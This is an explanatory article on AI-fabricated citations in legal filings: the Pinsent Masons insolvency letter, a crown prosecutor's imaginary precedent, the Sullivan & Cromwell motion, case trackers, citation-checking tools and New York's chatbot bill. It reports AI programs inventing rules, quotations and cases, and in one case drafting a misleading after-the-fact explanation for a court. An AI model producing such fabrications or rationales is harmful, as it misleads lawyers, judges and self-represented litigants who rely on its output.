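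The judge did not recognise the rule, looked it up, and asked the firm where the words came from. Lawyer A then pasted the genuine rule into the program, which correctly reported that the quoted wording was not in it and recommended withdrawing the claim. Lawyer A had an apology removed from the draft. The supervising solicitor, Samantha Poulton, understood from Lawyer A that the text was a summary and assumed it was based on real research. She asked for a letter apologising and explaining how Lawyer A had reached it. Lawyer A copied her message into the chat, and the program produced the requested explanation. The firm told the court that the text was a "summary conclusion" from several provisions and was never intended as a direct quotation.

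Mullen was "astonished". The first letter had repeated a hallucination, but he considered the second worse because he saw it mainly as a rationale constructed after the event. If the firm had given the true reason and apologised, he wrote, he might have required only payment of its clients' costs. Castel had made much the same point in Mata. Mullen accepted that Poulton and the partner, Steven Cottee, had not meant to mislead him. He was less sure about Lawyer A, who gave no evidence, though he thought the chats could well point to a serious lack of care rather than dishonesty. He considered contempt proceedings disproportionate, given the limited harm, Lawyer A's inexperience and the firm's decision to report itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

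*Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026), a post on the barrister-written UK Human Rights Blog, describes the case as "less about AI itself than about process". That is mostly right, since a few minutes on a free website would have prevented both letters, but the program's design probably contributed too. It answered correctly once it had the real rule, so a version that fetched the legislation before answering might not have invented the paragraph. Its warnings were also easy to lose. Lawyer A's email to Poulton contained the invented provision in bold, but not the warning or any mention of AI.

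The supervisors did not make up for this. Cottee, a solicitor for more than 25 years, took the text at face value. Poulton gave the letter a cursory look because Cottee had already approved it. She had once searched the Insolvency Act for such a power and found none, and she assumed that Lawyer A had found what she had missed. This chain of approvals fits Tromans's older point about trust much better than his "pyramid of quality control". But checking is harder to call "unworkable" here, because the whole letter depended on one paragraph of one rule.

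There was also no opponent to catch the mistake, as there had been in Mata and Ayinde. Nobody contests applications of this kind, and judges usually deal with them on paper between other work. Mullen noticed because he knew that part of the rules and the answer surprised him.

### A search result, and a hundred cases

Lawyer A at least knew that the text came from an AI program. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and that it understood the reference to have come from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges found her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Forey had raised a similar explanation without evidence, and it now looks less far-fetched. This kind of error is also difficult for a firm to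 control, because a lawyer who thinks of the task as an ordinary search may not think of the firm's AI policy. The duty in Ayinde still applies, since the judges expressly included information from internet searches.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a running list of such cases in the UK. In an article for Counsel magazine some time after September 2025, he put the number at at least 31. The total had reached 76 by 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). These totals include both suspected and confirmed cases.

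The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found far fewer cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Bureau had found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The Bureau and Lee are clearly counting differently, because Lee's list grew by 24 in eight weeks even though the Bureau's category is wider and includes AI-generated witness statements.

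According to the same Guardian report, most of this year's errors came from people without legal qualifications who were representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. Professional regulators have no power over them. Even in Al-Haroun, where the client had produced the false research, the judges concentrated on his solicitor. The quality of a free chatbot matters more to people who represent themselves, because they may not know how to check its answers. In 2023 a taxpayer named Harber gave a tribunal nine invented decisions that she said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied. When she asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine, its members pointed her to free case-law websites that she had not known existed.

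## Sullivan and Cromwell's 2026 apology and the proposed safeguards

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the oldest and most prestigious law firms in the United States, apologised to a New York bankruptcy court in April 2026 for a motion full of AI errors. Unlike Harber, who had not known about the free websites where anyone can look up a case, the firm had trained its lawyers to expect hallucinations and had a written policy on checking for them. The filing is therefore a fairer test than Mata of whether telling lawyers to verify their citations is enough.

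### The emergency motion

The firm represents the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings in a Chapter 15 case, an American proceeding that supports an insolvency abroad. On 9 April it filed a motion for emergency orders, some of them ex parte, meaning the judge would decide before hearing the other side. Boies Schiller Flexner, which represents Prince companies that object, found errors in the motion and alerted the firm.

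Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, learned of the errors on the evening of Thursday 16 April and wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn that Saturday. In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), he admitted that the errors included AI hallucinations and attached a schedule correcting each one. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* describes a three-page schedule with about three dozen entries, while Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* puts the total at 42. Neither figure is a count of fabricated cases, because some entries were invented passages from real cases. The motion also misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, and the firm attributed other mistakes to clerical error.

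According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, Dietderich said that the firm's lawyers get access to generative AI only after completing two training modules, and that the firm tracks completion. The modules cover invented cases, misread authorities and inaccurate quotations, and tell lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Skipping this verification breaches firm policy. Dietderich conceded that lawyers had not followed the policy on this motion and that the firm's review had also missed the errors. The legal commentator David Lat noted in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that the firm advertises its work advising OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI.

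Ignorance is a poor explanation for the errors in this motion. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, but under Sullivan and Cromwell's rules, anyone using AI on the motion should already have taken a course describing the kinds of errors it contained. The errors don't prove the training useless, because nobody outside the firm knows how many accurate filings its lawyers have prepared with AI. But a record that a lawyer took the course is not evidence that anyone opened the cases cited on 9 April.

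Boies Schiller had made a similar mistake earlier in the year as co-counsel in a proposed class action against Amazon. A lawyer at another firm had used AI on a filing, and Boies Schiller failed to catch the hallucinated material. Errors may be easier to find in an opponent's brief than in a colleague's, because lawyers read an opponent's brief looking for faults.

Dietderich accepted responsibility for missing the errors, and the firm rechecked its other filings in the case. Law360 mentioned no sanction. The admission came within two days, the kind of promptness Castel and Mullen had wanted from the lawyers before them.

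### What the site made of it

None of Artificial Lawyer's headlines from 22 to 27 April mentions the filing, but the site commented on it in the unsigned article *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI* (2026), about a Thomson Reuters product. The writer called the episode a "debacle" that had brought accuracy back to the profession's attention after people had long regarded it as "done now". The writer added that "Clearly accuracy is not 'done'" and that the new Thomson Reuters features "come at a good time".

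The writer also noticed that Sullivan & Cromwell had not named the AI tool, and hoped it was not from one of the better-known legal AI or research companies. Some of those companies sponsor the site, but the tool's identity matters anyway. A professional tool might have prevented some of the errors if a general-purpose chatbot produced them, but that remedy looks much weaker if the firm was already using a professional tool.

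Artificial Lawyer treated the case mainly as a problem of product accuracy and did not discuss the lawyers' breach of their own firm's policy. That emphasis may only reflect the article's subject. The comment is too slight to count as a judgment on who was at fault, and it can't be attributed to Tromans personally.

### A rising count

*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) put the total in Charlotin's worldwide database at 1,333 cases in April 2026, up from about 90 a year earlier. The total reached 1,398 by May and is almost certainly higher now.

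That is nearly a fifteenfold rise, but the count can rise even while the error rate falls if people prepare more filings with AI. For example, if people prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year and 1% contain a fabricated citation, there are 100 bad filings. If the next year brings 100,000 filings prepared with AI and the rate halves, there are 500.

The way the database works also affects the total. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. He adds cases as he learns of them. The earliest press coverage he lists dates from May 2025, so the low starting figure may partly reflect a new list that few people knew about. Judges and opponents are probably also looking harder than they did in 2023. On the other hand, the database leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that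 lawyers corrected before a court discussed them. (Charlotin has also developed a citation checker, PelAIkan, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.)

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a post on a Princeton University blog, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson described testing eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. They checked more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last, and GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. These rates are for unchecked output from free models that OpenAI has since superseded, not for what lawyers file.

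### What lawyers and their firms can do

The basic safeguard is for the lawyer to read every cited case. Even companies marketing a better tool do not claim that it removes this duty. LexisNexis (2025) told users to trust only linked citations and to vet each one before using it in a filing. In United States v. Farris, a court-appointed lawyer admitted using Westlaw CoCounsel, and the AI Incident Database says the product reportedly generated false quotations in the case. Restricting a firm's lawyers to approved tools may reduce errors, but someone still has to check for them.

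Firms can add a second review, which Sullivan & Cromwell also had. It is useful only if the second reviewer opens the sources again, which takes time. If each reviewer independently catches nine errors in ten, only one error in a hundred gets past both. More get through if the second reviewer relaxes because a colleague has already approved the document, as happened at Pinsent Masons. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him was fair, but firms should not assume that lawyers who sign late will avoid sanctions.

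A record covering the document itself would be better than a training certificate. In December 2025, Clearbrief, a company that makes software for litigators, launched a report that lists the citations in a draft and flags those needing attention. Its chief executive, Jacqueline Schafer, said partners were being punished for errors "they didn't personally make", according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). She described the report as documented proof that partners had met their ethical obligations. That claim is too strong if the partner only files the report away, because a court will want to know whether a person read the cases, not just which citations the software flagged.

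### How a citation checker works

A citation checker first picks out the citations in a document, then looks up each one. RealityCheck, which launched in March 2026, does the lookup without AI by comparing volume numbers, courts and case names with legal databases. It then uses AI for further analysis, according to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026). The separation is sensible because checking by fixed rules avoids the risk that AI will treat a fabricated case, such as Varghese, as real.

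Clearbrief's report is also meant to check whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. It gives a low "semantic score" where the two do not seem to match in meaning, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Clearbrief Launches Anti-Hallucination Feature* (2025). The site found it interesting that the company used older machine-learning methods for this, not generative AI. These methods can't invent a case, but they may still give a misleading score, for example when a sentence reverses a court's holding but shares most of its vocabulary with the judgment.

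Liu and colleagues divided citation errors into five types by what is needed to detect them. They planted errors in excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI, and added 300 examples from an earlier dataset to make a test of 1,300 excerpts. The best system they described was GPT-5 working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web repeatedly before deciding.

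| Error | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database of citations | 100% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | A database of citations | 97.1% |
| The quotation is not in the case | The text of the judgment | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | The text of the judgment | 84.0% |
| The page reference is wrong | The judgment with official page numbers | 18.2% |

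The last figure is so low because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. The 84% for misrepresented authorities is better than one might expect, but not high enough to replace reading them. If a brief misrepresents three authorities and the checker has an 84% chance of catching each, it will miss at least one about 41% of the time. The published rates also measure only how often GPT-5 caught errors, not how often it wrongly flagged a sound citation. GPT-5 also found more than ten typing errors that human authors had left in the old briefs.

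Citation checkers may also not cover every kind of source. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI did not check statutes, regulations or articles when Legal Tech Monitor's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) reviewed it. A checker with that gap would have missed the misquoted Bankruptcy Code in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion and the invented insolvency rule in Pinsent Masons's letter. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* pointed out a further limit, which is that confirming an authority is real does not show that the research included every important case.

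Matthew Lee, the barrister who tracks British cases, is wary of treating hallucinations as a purely technical problem. His article in Barrister Magazine sorts them into eight types and argues that current technology alone is unlikely to solve three: a real case with distorted facts or reasoning, a misleading paraphrase of a textbook, article or headnote, and a genuine source that already contains somebody else's hallucination. Even a careful reader could open a source of the third type, find the claim in it and be satisfied. The Princeton results suggest that software can catch more distorted cases than Lee's warning implies, although the errors the researchers planted may be easier to spot than real ones. The researchers did not test sources that already contained hallucinations.

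### What software makers can do

Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel now keeps a "citation ledger" of what it retrieves during a session and can cite only items in that ledger. If this works as described, it should stop the tool from citing a case it never found. It would not stop the tool from misreading a case it did find, which was the more common fault in Stanford's published examples. The company also has lawyers define the correct output for each type of task and tests new features against that standard before release. The account in Artificial Lawyer included no accuracy figures to support the marketing term "fiduciary-grade".

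Artificial Lawyer has shown interest in citation checkers since at least September 2025, when it wrote that a Westlaw feature that flags unverifiable citations "should really help" with hallucinated cases. The comment accompanied a video sponsored by Thomson Reuters, although the site's summary of the video also called human verification "crucial".

A sponsored article took a very different line on the day the site wrote about the debacle. In *Why ‘Go to Trial’ AI Must Be Accurate*, Dowling (2026) promoted TrialView, the evidence-search system he founded. He claimed 99% accuracy in the company's own tests and promised lawyers time for their arguments "rather than checking their AI generated outputs". Finding evidence is a different task from finding case law, but the promise is still bad. At that rate, a chronology with 200 entries would contain two errors, and one of them might be the date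 that decides the case.

Published tests by outsiders would make such claims easier to judge. Tromans had asked for shared benchmarks in 2024, and the site kept covering attempts to create them. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Accuracy* lists an article about a charter from Litig, a British legal technology group, which awards a badge to companies that sign up. It also lists one about an October 2025 test of legal research tools in which key companies did not take part. Vendors that expect a poor result can stay out of a voluntary test.

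Some people expect better models to make much of this unnecessary. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, said in February 2026 that hallucinations would "very likely soon be things of the past". Lee hopes Vos is right, but argued in Barrister Magazine that even a low error rate is a problem when one undetected mistake can decide a case.

### What courts can do

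Courts could make citations easier to check as well as punishing those who fail to check them. Liu and colleagues want free public access to all American judgments with official page numbers, which would help software and people who cannot afford Westlaw. Canada's free database, CanLII, lets anyone check whether a case exists, though it does not allow automated access. Liu and colleagues also suggest that courts screen documents when parties file them, and that guides for people without lawyers explain hallucinations, the possible penalties and how to verify a citation. Screening does not depend on the person who made the mistake, and it would help in applications that nobody contests.

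A London barrister quoted by the International Bar Association proposed that lawyers disclose where they used AI in preparing their pleadings. Judges would then know where to check. But lawyers who did not realise they were using AI would not disclose it, and the prosecutor who relied on a search result may have been one of them.

### New York's bill on chatbot advice

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make chatbot operators liable for damages. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, cited chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers and people harmed by AI misinformation. She said that people could still ask questions and get general advice under the bill, as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional, and that professionals could keep using AI.

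The text appears to go further. It covers any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave it, and telling users they were talking to a machine would not protect the operator from liability. In March 2026 Artificial Lawyer published an unsigned article, *New York's Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism*. It argued that, read broadly, the bill would reserve useful legal AI for lawyers and reduce access to justice for everyone else. On that reading, the bill could also stop a company's sales staff from using an AI system to choose and sign a standard confidentiality agreement. But the article acknowledged Gonzalez's narrower explanation and said a bill that only prevented impersonation would be "a good thing", so its accusation of protectionism is less firm than the headline suggests.

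Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, made similar objections in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He expected operators to disable legal features to avoid being sued, which would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. He also pointed out that the bill exempts developers that license their models to other companies, even though those developers often control how the chatbot behaves. He proposed instead a law against false claims of a licence or of review by a human professional.

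The site's article accepts that tool makers should be liable for a chatbot that poses as a lawyer, but opposes liability for one that merely answers legal questions. It does not address the situation behind most fabricated citations, in which a chatbot invents a case without claiming to be a lawyer. The writer objected that an operator could be liable even if its chatbot explained its limits and recommended a real lawyer, which suggests that the site thinks warnings should affect liability. At Pinsent Masons, such warnings did not stop Lawyer A from sending the letter.
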